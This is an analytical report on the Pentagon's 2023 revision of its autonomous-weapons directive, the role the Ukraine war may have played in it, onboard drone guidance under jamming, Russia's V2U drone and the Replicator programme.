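# The drone war in Ukraine and the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons

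## The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons and its revision in January 2023

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the US Department of Defense's policy on weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human help. The Pentagon (which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) first issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it with a revised text on 25 January 2023, eleven months after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Both armies have used millions of drones in the war, and because radio jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, both have turned to onboard software that can finish an attack without the pilot. A presidential order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for another update of the directive within 90 days.

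The Pentagon revised its rule on autonomous weapons in January 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the war caused the revision. The war may have changed the rule itself, or only how officials read and used it. The first evidence to consider is the text and the explanations of the people who rewrote it.

The Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office produced the 2023 revision. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies how militaries adopt new technology, did most of the public explaining. His University of Pennsylvania (2024) curriculum vitae lists him at the Pentagon from April 2022 to August 2024, as director of the office and as a deputy assistant secretary of defense. At a think-tank event, CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), he said that Colin Kahl, then the under secretary for policy, had created the office to give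 policy staff a bigger role in speeding up the adoption of AI, autonomy, hypersonics and similar technologies. The Pentagon later merged it with the office that handles the policy side of the defense budget, and Horowitz ran the combined office.

### What the directive requires

The directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls a weapon system autonomous if it can select and engage targets on its own after someone has switched it on. A supervised system, in which an operator can step in and stop an attack, still counts as autonomous because it can begin one without the operator's input. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still track and identify possible targets, rank them, time the shot, and steer itself onto the chosen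 target at the end of its flight (terminal guidance). Fire-and-forget missiles, which nobody controls after launch, also count as semi-autonomous if crews use them in ways that make it likely the seeker will find only the intended targets.

The 2023 text is the first to define "specific target group", a term that had caused confusion for a decade. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a particular model of tank does not. A munition sent to hit any tanks of a given model that it finds is therefore autonomous, while one aimed at a formation that an officer has picked is semi-autonomous. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, compared the old and new texts line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) and judged this the most significant clarification in the revision. Some cases remain unsettled. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons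 Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the drones may now attack them individually as remnants of the group the commander approved.

With both classes of weapon, the people who command and operate them must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The revision kept that wording, which Scharre thought important because American diplomats had built their position at the United Nations around it. "Appropriate" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, US officials told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the setting in which a weapon operates.

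Some autonomous weapons must pass two senior reviews in addition to the testing and legal checks that every weapon gets. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development (for a major programme, the acquisition stage called Milestone B). A second approval is required before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers must be satisfied that the weapon will complete its attack within the time and area the commander intends, and that it will break off or request more input if it cannot. They also consider the risk to people and objects that are not targets.

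Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode don't need senior review. Supervised autonomous weapons are exempt when they defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack. They are also exempt when they defend uncrewed vehicles, provided they fire only at equipment. Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment are exempt too. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. American policy therefore does not ban attack drones that pick their own targets, but it generally requires senior officials to approve them.

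### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense, and much of the added text is procedural. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required a review but left programme managers unsure whom to ask. Requests now go to the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. A one-page flowchart helps staff work out whether a weapon needs review, and a new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group advises them and supports the senior reviewers. The revision also added the five principles for military AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) and assigned duties to offices that did not exist in 2012.

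Some changes make the rule stricter. Weapons must now keep to geographic limits as well as time limits, and a previously approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. Other changes loosen the rule. The old exemption for defensive weapons covered only weapons located at the crewed bases or platforms they defended. The new one allows the weapon to be elsewhere on a network and also covers the defense of uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work" there. A robot dog hauling supplies could carry an autonomous cannon to protect itself, without senior approval, if the cannon fired only at equipment. The waiver is also easier to request. Under the 2012 wording, three officials requested it together, but in theory any one of four can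 now do so. The waiver clause also no longer excludes the legal review, although a separate paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews.

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive said that "in the event of degraded or lost communications," semi-autonomous weapons aboard drones must not pick and attack targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The 2023 text omits this rule, which covered drones that lost their link to jamming. The omission changes less than it seems to, because a drone that chooses a new target after losing its link meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. An attack drone of that kind still has to go through senior review, and the 2012 text already let officials approve one by the same route. The omission also need not reflect the war in Ukraine, since the Pentagon already knew about jamming and listed it in the 2012 glossary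 among the causes of weapon failure.

Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the revision made autonomous weapons easier to build. He told Breaking Defense that it looked like extra control but was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light," because they could now see what they would have to go through.

### What Horowitz said about the reasons, and when

At a symposium in Washington on 17 May 2022, less than three months into the war, Horowitz discussed revising the directive. Air Force Times (2022) quoted him as saying it was "an opportune time" to look at the directive again, given the progress in AI. According to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022), he explained that Pentagon directives need to be revisited every ten years and that this one predated the department's AI center and its AI principles. He also confirmed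 that no part of the Pentagon had yet triggered the full review.

A week later he gave the interview reported in Breaking Defense's *Updated autonomous weapons rules coming for the Pentagon* (2022). He said his office's instinct was that "the fundamental approach in the directive remains sound." The article attributed the revision to the ten-year rule, not to any expected technological breakthrough. It mentions Ukraine once, in the reporter's own aside about the Switchblade, a small loitering munition that the United States had sent there.

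At the release in January 2023, he called the revision "not a major policy change" and emphasized how much larger a role the Pentagon now expected AI to play in its operations, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. He told reporters that the release "was driven by the timelines of DoD bureaucracy." Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who signed the directive, pointed to "dramatic advances in technology" in a statement that GovCon Wire carried. The Pentagon's own news story, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), came closest to mentioning the war. It gave "changes in the security environment" as one reason for the update but did not specify the changes. The phrase could refer to Ukraine or, just as plausibly, to China, the competitor around which the Pentagon had built its defense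 strategy.

Outside commentators linked the revision to the war sooner. In February 2023, a commentary in Fortune (2023) presented it as reflecting what militaries had learned from fighting in Ukraine and Nagorno-Karabakh. Kahn (2023) was more careful in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, writing that the spread of AI and drones in the war made the update "rather timely" but not addressing the drafters' motives.

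By January 2024 Horowitz was including the war in his own explanation of the update. Asked at the CSIS event what the update was for, he listed the boom in commercial AI and the department's new offices and strategies. He then brought up the "cat and mouse game" of jamming between Russia and Ukraine, and said autonomy was one way for a military to deal with it. But he ended his answer by calling the revision "mostly a good governance move," meant to make clear what the policy did and did not allow.

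In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published nine months after he left the Pentagon, Horowitz (2025) was more definite about the war's role in the revision. He wrote that the war had shown AI-enabled weapons to be both useful and necessary, since electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted systems. He listed this among the reasons for the revision, along with the ten-year rule, the progress in AI, the changes in the department and the misreadings of the 2012 text. In a March 2026 interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he described onboard guidance for the last stretch of an attack as "an absolute necessity" for militaries that face heavy jamming.

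The later account is compatible with the earlier ones. News reports quote only parts of a briefing, and an official presenting a policy on autonomous weapons in January 2023 may well have preferred not to tie it to a war in which his government was arming one side. Still, the earlier statements probably deserve more weight. Horowitz made them while his office was working on the text or had just finished it, and they fit the text, in which most of the additions deal with AI policy, reorganization or confusion about the review. Even without an invasion, the ten-year rule would have forced the Pentagon to decide around the end of 2022 whether to renew, rewrite or cancel the directive. By 2025, Horowitz was arguing for faster adoption of autonomy, with a possible war in the Indo-Pacific in mind, and Ukraine was the best example available. Most likely, the war added urgency to a revision that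 was made for other reasons, and the later account overstates its importance.

### Three misreadings

The reason he has stressed most is that people misread the 2012 directive. He told CSIS that observers outside the Pentagon suspected it of "building killer robots in the basement," while some staff inside believed that the directive prohibited autonomous weapons. Senior officers were confused too. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* cites General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command. In 2021 he said that his own limit was to require a human in any decision to use lethal force against another human, and he thought that this was well within current policy, although no Pentagon policy contained such a requirement.

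In a 2025 article, Horowitz disputes three of these beliefs. The first is that the directive bans some or all autonomous weapons. It bans none, but it requires senior review for some. The second, which he considers the most pernicious, is that a human must be "in the loop" whenever a weapon fires. That phrase does not appear in the directive, and he says his office left it out on purpose. The directive requires human judgment, which a person can exercise before the weapon selects a target.

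His main example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has put on ships since 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft. Normally a person controls it. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator switches on an automatic mode, and the gun picks its own targets. Nobody approves each shot, but a commander has authorized the system's use and an operator has judged it necessary. Because the Phalanx is purely defensive, it needs no senior review.

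Horowitz then imagines a future air-to-air missile with AI targeting, fired where communications do not work, so nobody can call it back. A commander authorizes force, a pilot launches the missile, and the missile turns on its seeker, looks for a target with a computer vision algorithm and destroys what it finds. Horowitz sees this as the same chain of decisions as with today's radar-guided missiles, only with a smarter seeker. That seems right as a point about accountability, but the smarter seeker can change how the missile is classified under the directive. The missile is semi-autonomous if the pilot has picked out a particular aircraft or formation, but it is autonomous and would need senior review if it is free to choose among whatever enemy aircraft it meets. Horowitz grants that some cases are harder, such as an autonomous tank, which he expects to need close human oversight because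 it would meet such a variety of situations and targets. His rule of thumb is that autonomy works best where the battlefield is "cleaner," as it is at sea or in the air.

The directive does not restrict research, prototypes or experiments, contrary to the third belief, because the first review comes only when a weapon is about to enter formal development. He had told reporters the same in January 2023.

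Horowitz says these beliefs held back autonomous weapons by creating "fear of bureaucratic constraints." The fear had some basis. At CSIS, sixteen months before the 2025 article and while still in office, he called getting the approvals "a huge bureaucratic lift," though in the article he maintains that the requirements place no undue burden on a service that wants such a weapon. Even a programme manager who had read the directive correctly might have avoided the review.

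### Human Rights Watch's objections

In a critique written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, Human Rights Watch calls the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. The group, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, wants governments to prohibit weapons that select and engage targets without "meaningful human control," and autonomous weapons that target people. The directive allows both, subject to a review that the deputy secretary can waive, and leaves open what an "appropriate" level of judgment is and who decides. It binds only the Pentagon, and not the CIA, which has flown armed drones of its own.

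Much of the criticism concerns wording. The 2012 text required measures to "ensure" that a weapon works as intended, while the 2023 text calls for "sufficient confidence" that it will. The revision also cut references to "control," including a phrase about losing control of a weapon to unauthorized parties. An "unintended engagement" used to mean force that resulted in damage to unintended targets and now means force used against them. Human Rights Watch feared that the new definition would overlook harm to civilians who were never the target.

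A Pentagon official, who could not be named under the ground rules, answered some of these points in a briefing for campaigners on 30 January 2023. He said the department had dropped "control" for "technical accuracy," because the word raised questions about how it differed from "judgment." He also said the new definition of unintended engagement was meant to be broader, not narrower. The text partly supports this, since the definition still includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage. His answer on "control" addresses the criticism less well. The United States had objected to the word for years in international talks, and Horowitz later explained that "meaningful human control" implies a degree of supervision that many existing precision-guided weapons do not meet. The Pentagon avoids the phrase for that reason, while campaigners see the same shortfall as grounds for regulating more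 weapons.

They also asked whether any weapon had ever gone through senior review. In 2019 a spokesperson said none had needed to, and Horowitz said much the same in May 2022. This time the official would not comment on individual weapons.

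## How jamming in Ukraine pushed drones toward onboard guidance

In 2022 pilots controlled almost every small drone in the war by radio. Soldiers first used shop-bought quadcopters to watch the enemy and drop grenades, then turned to FPV drones, which a pilot steers into the target using the drone's own camera. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Ukraine and Russia were both producing several million a year (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*). By mid-2026 drones were flying roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

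A drone's weak point is its radio link. A jammer fills the drone's frequencies with noise, which drowns out the pilot's commands or the video coming back. Jamming satellite signals prevents the drone from working out its position. Many jammed drones drift off course or crash. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in late 2024 and early 2025, later wrote that standard FPV drones were "highly susceptible" to jamming and that the experience had left him a bit disillusioned. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, thinks Jajcay was right at the time but that onboard software has since largely solved the problem.

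### Frequencies, cables and software

The simplest response to jamming is to change frequency. This costs little, but it works only until the other side finds the new frequency and jams it too.

Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming by replacing the radio link with a thin cable, which unspools as the drone flies and carries the pilot's commands and the video. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* notes that the cable adds weight, cuts the payload and limits how long the drone can fly. This solution raises the fewest problems for American policy, because the pilot stays in control until impact. Directive 3000.09 may not apply, because the Department of Defense excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand and gives wire-guided weapons as one of its two examples.

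Onboard software needs no cable, so the drone keeps its range and payload, but the pilot may lose the chance to call off the attack.

### From target lock to impact

With terminal guidance, the pilot still flies most of the mission. Once the pilot spots a target in the video and marks it, the software tracks the target's image from frame to frame and steers the drone toward it. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone carries on to impact. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters about a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank, and said that without the guidance "we simply could not hit it."

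Some of this software is very basic. Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, follows a moving object that stands out from its background but, according to CSIS, does not identify it. Other systems recognize kinds of vehicle. Mex said that his was trained on a stored set of motorcycles, cars and so on, and that if he placed his mark from two or three kilometres away from a car, the software would adjust to it. CSIS found that the distance at which software in Ukraine could recognize a target had grown from 300 metres to an average of about one kilometre in combat, and up to two in ideal conditions.

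This kind of guidance can fail when bad weather disrupts the sensors or when the target is fast or camouflaged. A basic tracker like the Molniya's cannot tell a military truck from a civilian one, so it depends entirely on the pilot having marked the right target. Software that does recognize vehicles can be fooled. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* describes Russian vehicles painted with zebra-like stripes, apparently to make them look unlike the vehicles in the training data. Ukraine's defense ministry says its software can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, but that is the ministry's own account, and a model that can handle current decoys may need new data for the next ones. Even with better tracking, the pilot cannot stop the drone if a civilian car pulls up beside the target after the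 link is lost.

### How much the guidance helps

According to CSIS's study of Ukraine, which covers events up to December 2024, drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets about 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for drones without it. Autonomous navigation here includes guidance over the last stretch of flight. Crews could often use one or two drones for a job that had taken eight or nine.

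The claimed hit rates are consistent with the claimed number of drones needed per hit. If each drone hits with probability *p*, a crew needs an average of 1/*p* drones for one hit, which is five to ten at the lower rates and fewer than two at the higher ones. This is weak confirmation, because one figure may have been calculated from the other. The study also describes the improvement as "three to four times", which is right only if the hit rate started near 20 percent. From 10 percent, the gain would be at least sevenfold.

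It is also unclear who measured the rates. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell such systems, and its summary does not tie the rates to a trial or a count of strikes. The standard for a hit was loose, since Ukrainian forces expected the drone to land within a "reasonable radius" and not on a particular point of the target. The comparison also reflects more than the effect of jamming, because the software makes up for unskilled pilots. Guided drones were still rare, and units may well have saved them for good crews or promising targets. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half of one percent of that year's production. It is plausible that guidance raised the hit rate, and pilots like Mex support this, but the exact rates are best read as what people close to the programme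 believed at the end of 2024.

Onboard guidance has reduced drone losses more than it has reduced the number of people needed for each strike. CSIS estimated that in mid-2026 a strike by one FPV drone still took three to six people: a pilot, someone to watch the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer to prepare the payload and a commander to approve the attack. But the pilot needs less skill. CSIS was told that soldiers could learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

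### The spread since 2025

Short-range FPV drones were the first to get AI targeting on a large scale, starting in 2025, according to Axe. By November 2025, Ukraine had introduced dozens of guidance systems, some of which were installed in thousands of drones, a small number compared with its output of millions. People in the industry told Reuters that the software often still needed improvement. Russia has put basic AI functions in every Molniya model now in mass production, and CSIS cites reports of about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025 alone.

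In 2026 the software moved to fixed-wing "middle strike" drones, which Ukraine builds in the tens of thousands each year. From that spring they attacked Russian supply convoys far behind the front, in a zone that Axe puts at around 150 miles deep and Ukraine's defense ministry at up to 200 kilometres. Longer flights are harder for the software because a drone has to navigate without satellite signals, by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, and may arrive long after anyone last saw the target.

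By October 2026, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua was asking why jamming might be losing its effect and what dummy targets could do instead (*Спинити розвиток вже неможливо*, 2026). Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI might take the lead in battlefield decisions by 2027, according to Kakissis's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

Most drones still depend on human operators. In June 2026, Valle wrote in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that people still flew the drones in Ukraine by hand until the last part of the attack. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* says that drones with machine learning generally need an operator to identify the target and some communication during the flight. By the end of 2024, swarms that coordinate their own attacks had been used in Ukraine only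 in small experiments. That December, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people operated all the machines remotely.

### Russia's V2U

The most likely exception is the V2U, a Russian attack drone that appeared in 2025. That June, Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russian forces were using it on the Sumy front and that its key feature was the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, 2025). It also navigates by matching its camera's view to stored images. The Ukrainian specialist Serhii Beskrestnov said that the Russians had also begun training it to dodge Ukraine's small interceptor drones (Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, 2025).

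An operator could take over the early V2U and fly it manually through a Ukrainian mobile network, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. Drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for this, but those intercepted in October and November had no modem or any other link to the outside. CSIS treats the change as the main evidence that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone in combat.

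The later drones had no modem, which is good evidence that nobody was steering them. That alone doesn't show that they chose their own targets, because a drone with no link could also fly to a fixed point. The evidence for target selection is the recognition software that Ukrainian specialists reported finding on board, along with accounts of how the drones behaved. In the most dramatic account, from May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route on detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS interprets this as target selection by the group, but the attack happened before Ukraine recovered any drones without modems, so an operator might have redirected them. V2Us may also recognize one another by markings painted on their wings, though CSIS acknowledges that this is an inference from images.

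Nearly all the technical evidence comes from Ukraine, which has the wreckage but is also a party to the war. But its specialists have not always favoured the more alarming explanation. When Russia's Lancet attack drones hit fast Ukrainian naval drones, the manufacturer's reporting suggested that AI had guided the final approach, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage thought a human had been steering.

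*Defining Autonomy* is inconsistent on the V2U. It first says that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", with Russia closest, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The two statements may rest on different standards. The paper uses end-to-end autonomy to mean that a machine takes a goal, plans its own route, finds the target and works out how to strike it. The Pentagon's definition requires only that a weapon can select and engage targets on its own. The V2U of late 2025 probably meets the Pentagon's definition, even if it doesn't meet the stricter one. It is unknown how often the V2U picks a lawful target.

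### One drone, three cases

If an American unit sent an attack drone like those in Ukraine after Russian supply trucks, the drone's classification under the Pentagon's directive would depend on what its software does after the pilot loses contact with it.

In the first case, the pilot marks a truck, jamming cuts the link, and the drone keeps its lock and hits the truck. Because an operator selected the truck and the software only steered the drone onto it, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon and needs no senior review.

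Even in this case, it can be unclear whether the pilot chose the target. If the pilot places a rough mark from far off and the software moves it onto the nearest vehicle, the pilot's choice is clear when there is one truck on the road but much less clear when there are five. The drone would still be semi-autonomous if the pilot had selected all five as a group. Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, was close to the limit of what counts as semi-autonomous. According to Just Security, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could identify and prioritize targets and keep going after losing the signal.

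In the second case, the pilot flies the drone to an assigned area, where the software searches for and attacks the first military truck it recognizes. Ukraine's defense ministry gives a similar description of its middle-strike drones, saying that an operator flies them to a designated target grid and the onboard system then recognizes a target, locks on and dives. Ukraine says that a human must make any decision to strike. It may count the choice of grid as that decision, or an operator may confirm the lock where the link allows. Under the American definitions, the drone is semi-autonomous if the software only proposes a truck and waits for the pilot's approval. If it attacks without approval, it is autonomous, because "any military truck in this grid" is a type of target and not a specific group, and it would need senior review. It would still need that review if an operator could watch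 and cancel the attack, since the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defense.

The same flight could count as semi-autonomous under the directive's provision for fire-and-forget weapons if scouts had just seen a particular convoy in the area and the crew timed the launch so that the drone would probably find only those trucks. That argument gets weaker the longer the drone flies, and middle-strike drones fly long distances.

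The second case and the problem it raises did not begin with AI. Just Security notes that Israel's Harpy, which has hunted enemy radars since the early 1990s, was arguably an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. But now a drone from the first case may need little more than new software to become one from the second. The 2023 directive requires senior review when a modification turns a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

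In the third case, the drone has no assigned area and attacks any suitable target it finds. This drone too is an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, but the reviewers could not properly approve it. Scharre concluded from the directive's limits on time and area that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in both. A drone's battery limits how far it can go, but a commander does not choose that limit. The deputy secretary may waive the senior review and its criteria in urgent cases, but the limits on time and area would still apply because they also appear in a separate paragraph that the waiver clause does not mention. The V2Us of May 2025 fall into this third case if the account of them is accurate and no operator redirected them.

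### The clause on lost communications

In 2023 the Pentagon dropped a rule that barred semi-autonomous drones from picking new targets after losing their link. The rule covered almost exactly this situation. The drone in the first case would have complied with it, but a drone that lost its link, abandoned the marked truck and looked for another would have broken it.

Under the 2023 text, a drone built to search again after jamming would still need senior review, even if it searched only as a fallback, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons excludes any weapon intended to work autonomously in even one mode.

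The two versions could differ over accidents. If smoke hides the marked truck after the link is lost, the software might lock onto the truck beside it when the smoke clears. The Department of Defense's 2012 clause required engineers to design the drone to prevent this, whether or not anyone intended it. Under the 2023 wording, the drone is still semi-autonomous because nobody intended it to choose a target, and the switch counts as a failure that testing should have made unlikely. This somewhat weaker safeguard applies to the most common kind of guided drone in Ukraine.

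Other parts of the 2023 text partly make up for the loss. Weapons must now work against adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures", a phrase the older directive lacked. The revision also kept the requirement that a weapon break off or seek an operator's input when it can't carry out an attack as intended. A jammed drone can't contact its operator, so it has to break off if it loses track of the truck.

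## Replicator and the case for cheap drones in large numbers, 2023 to 2025

On 28 August 2023, seven months after signing the revised directive, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced the Replicator programme. She promised to field, within 18 to 24 months, "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems, meaning ones cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them. The military services would do most of the buying. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, would coordinate them and help remove delays.

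### China as the problem, Ukraine as the proof

Hicks presented Replicator as an answer to China's size. TWZ (2023) quotes her describing China's biggest advantage as "mass: more ships, more missiles, more people," which the United States would counter with mass of its own. She cited Ukraine to show that technology from commercial and non-traditional companies could be "decisive in defending against modern military aggression." Her examples were Starlink satellite internet, commercial satellite images and one drone, the Switchblade loitering munition. She also wanted systems that could cope with "degraded, or denied" bandwidth. Drones in Ukraine had to do this under jamming, but TWZ does not report her making that comparison.

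In a second speech, on 6 September, she drew more directly on the war. According to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), she asked her audience to imagine flocks of drones flying a range of missions, "building on what we've seen in Ukraine." The Cipher Brief also quotes her as saying, "We've seen in Ukraine what low-cost, attritable systems can do." Her vision also included solar-powered sensor pods at sea, ground vehicles carrying supplies, and satellites too numerous to destroy. She was talking about China when she said such systems could help "a determined defender stop a larger aggressor," but the description also fits Ukraine well.

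In London in December 2024, Hicks tied the programme more closely to the war. She said that the fighting had accelerated the use of low-cost autonomous systems and that the Pentagon had embraced this trend through Replicator, the Department of Defense reported. Taken alone, her remarks suggest that the Pentagon started the programme in response to the war.

### How the programme took shape

*Move Fast and Scale*, the fullest account of Replicator's origins, gives the war a smaller part. The history, published in June 2026 by Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, says the main motive was to change the Pentagon's weapons buying quickly enough to deter China. In June 2023 Hicks's adviser Joy Shanaberger suggested that the department's leaders concentrate on delivering one capability fast, as a demonstration to a cynical bureaucracy. The plan, called "Trojan Horse" and then "The Thing,"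 did not specify a weapon at first.

Hicks chose drones because she thought the services had neglected them for years. She had watched the Air Force resist buying Predators for Iraq and Afghanistan, and the Navy turn a planned carrier-based attack drone into a refuelling tanker. Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight any war with China, had also put attritable systems at the top of its list of things for DIU to speed up.

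Hicks and Sherman discuss Ukraine mainly as evidence about industry. They write that the response to Russia's invasion helped expose labour shortages, fragile supply chains and poor contracting. They describe no study of Ukrainian drone tactics, and the written criteria for choosing a capability do not mention the war.

The two have an obvious interest in how people remember Replicator, and they were writing three years later. They also had a reason to stress China, because Congress was receptive to arguments about it. But the 2023 speeches also put China first, as did the Defense Innovation Unit's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023), which said the first round was meant to counter China's military mass.

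The war had more influence on the people who ran the programme and on one of its first purchases. T.S. Allen, an Army officer who became director of Replicator's first round, had worked on Ukrainian issues for a year and a half before he joined. In Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), a panel held that August, he recalled being frustrated that drones saturated the Ukrainian battlefield while American motor pools had almost none. Ukrainians updated their software in days or weeks, while the Pentagon took months or years. Aditi Kumar, then DIU's deputy director, said the Switchblade appealed to the team because it was already in use in Ukraine and ready for larger production, so the Pentagon could build more while it was still getting reports from the front. Hicks might well have launched Replicator without the war, but she would have had less evidence that cheap drones worked and fewer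 colleagues impatient to buy them.

### What the money bought

Replicator's first round cost about $1 billion, split roughly evenly over two years. Hicks had said she would not ask for new money in the 2024 budget, so the Pentagon looked for unspent funds in existing programmes. Congress passed that budget six months late and acknowledged "more than $200,000,000" for Replicator. Hicks and Sherman say this figure was deliberately lower than the real one, because the budget lines would have revealed what the Pentagon was buying.

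Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, and deliveries began in May 2024. The Pentagon announced a second group that November. Some purchases remain secret, but the known ones include the Switchblade 600, a larger version of the Switchblade that Air University's *Defense Community Increasing Pace of Innovation Hicks Says* describes as launchable from land, ships and aircraft. The Army got Ghost-X and C-100 reconnaissance drones, and the Marines got Altius-600 loitering munitions. Replicator also sped up an Air Force project to make long-range strikes cheaper and helped the Navy buy uncrewed boats, which Allen expects to be its most important result. Some of the money went to software that lets different craft communicate and work together.

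Replicator's systems cost far less than an American cruise missile, which costs about $2 million, but far more than the FPV drones widely used in Ukraine. If $1 billion paid for between 2,000 and 10,000 systems, the average price was $100,000 to $500,000, including software. At Brookings, Allen put the price of an FPV drone in Ukraine at about $1,000, so the average Replicator system cost at least 100 times as much.

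### Precise mass and a war in the Pacific

Michael Horowitz, whose office had rewritten the directive, also helped shape Replicator. Hicks and Sherman say his advice on whether the Pentagon could deliver in time was especially influential, and that his team's analysis contributed to the promise of "multiple thousands in multiple domains."

Horowitz calls his theory of why numbers matter again "precise mass." In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he traces it to the combination of AI and autonomy, commercial manufacturing, and the spread of precision guidance, which is now about fifty years old. For decades accurate weapons were expensive, so rich countries owned most of them and bought few. Now almost any country, and some armed groups, can hit distant targets accurately and cheaply. His example is the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen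 sent drones costing $20,000 to $50,000 against ships, and the US Navy fired $2 million missiles to stop them. The Navy was spending 40 to 100 times as much per shot, which even a rich country could not keep up for long against China.

Horowitz calls Ukraine the best illustration of precise mass, but he doesn't think drones have made other weapons obsolete. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Autonomous Ukraine*, recorded as the war neared its fourth anniversary, he says that armies now need drones in addition to weapons such as artillery and machine guns. He also sees many situations that call for a costly bomber or cruise missile.

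He is most confident in applying the lesson about jamming to the Pacific. During the campaigns against terrorist groups, American crews could watch a missile all the way to its target because nobody was jamming the signal. A war with China would involve heavy jamming, which he says makes more autonomy in weapons "an inevitability." He adds that a human must always be responsible for the use of force but need not supervise the weapon until impact, just as nobody supervises a bullet. The comparison works for a drone that flies on to a target its pilot has marked, but less well for one that searches for a target, because a bullet cannot choose whom to hit.

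Cost is another obstacle to autonomy, though probably a temporary one. Allen said that a chip good enough to find the weak point on a tank would add $1,000 to an FPV drone, doubling its price. The chip would still save an army money per target destroyed if it more than doubled the hit rate, and CSIS reported a larger improvement than that for guided drones in Ukraine.

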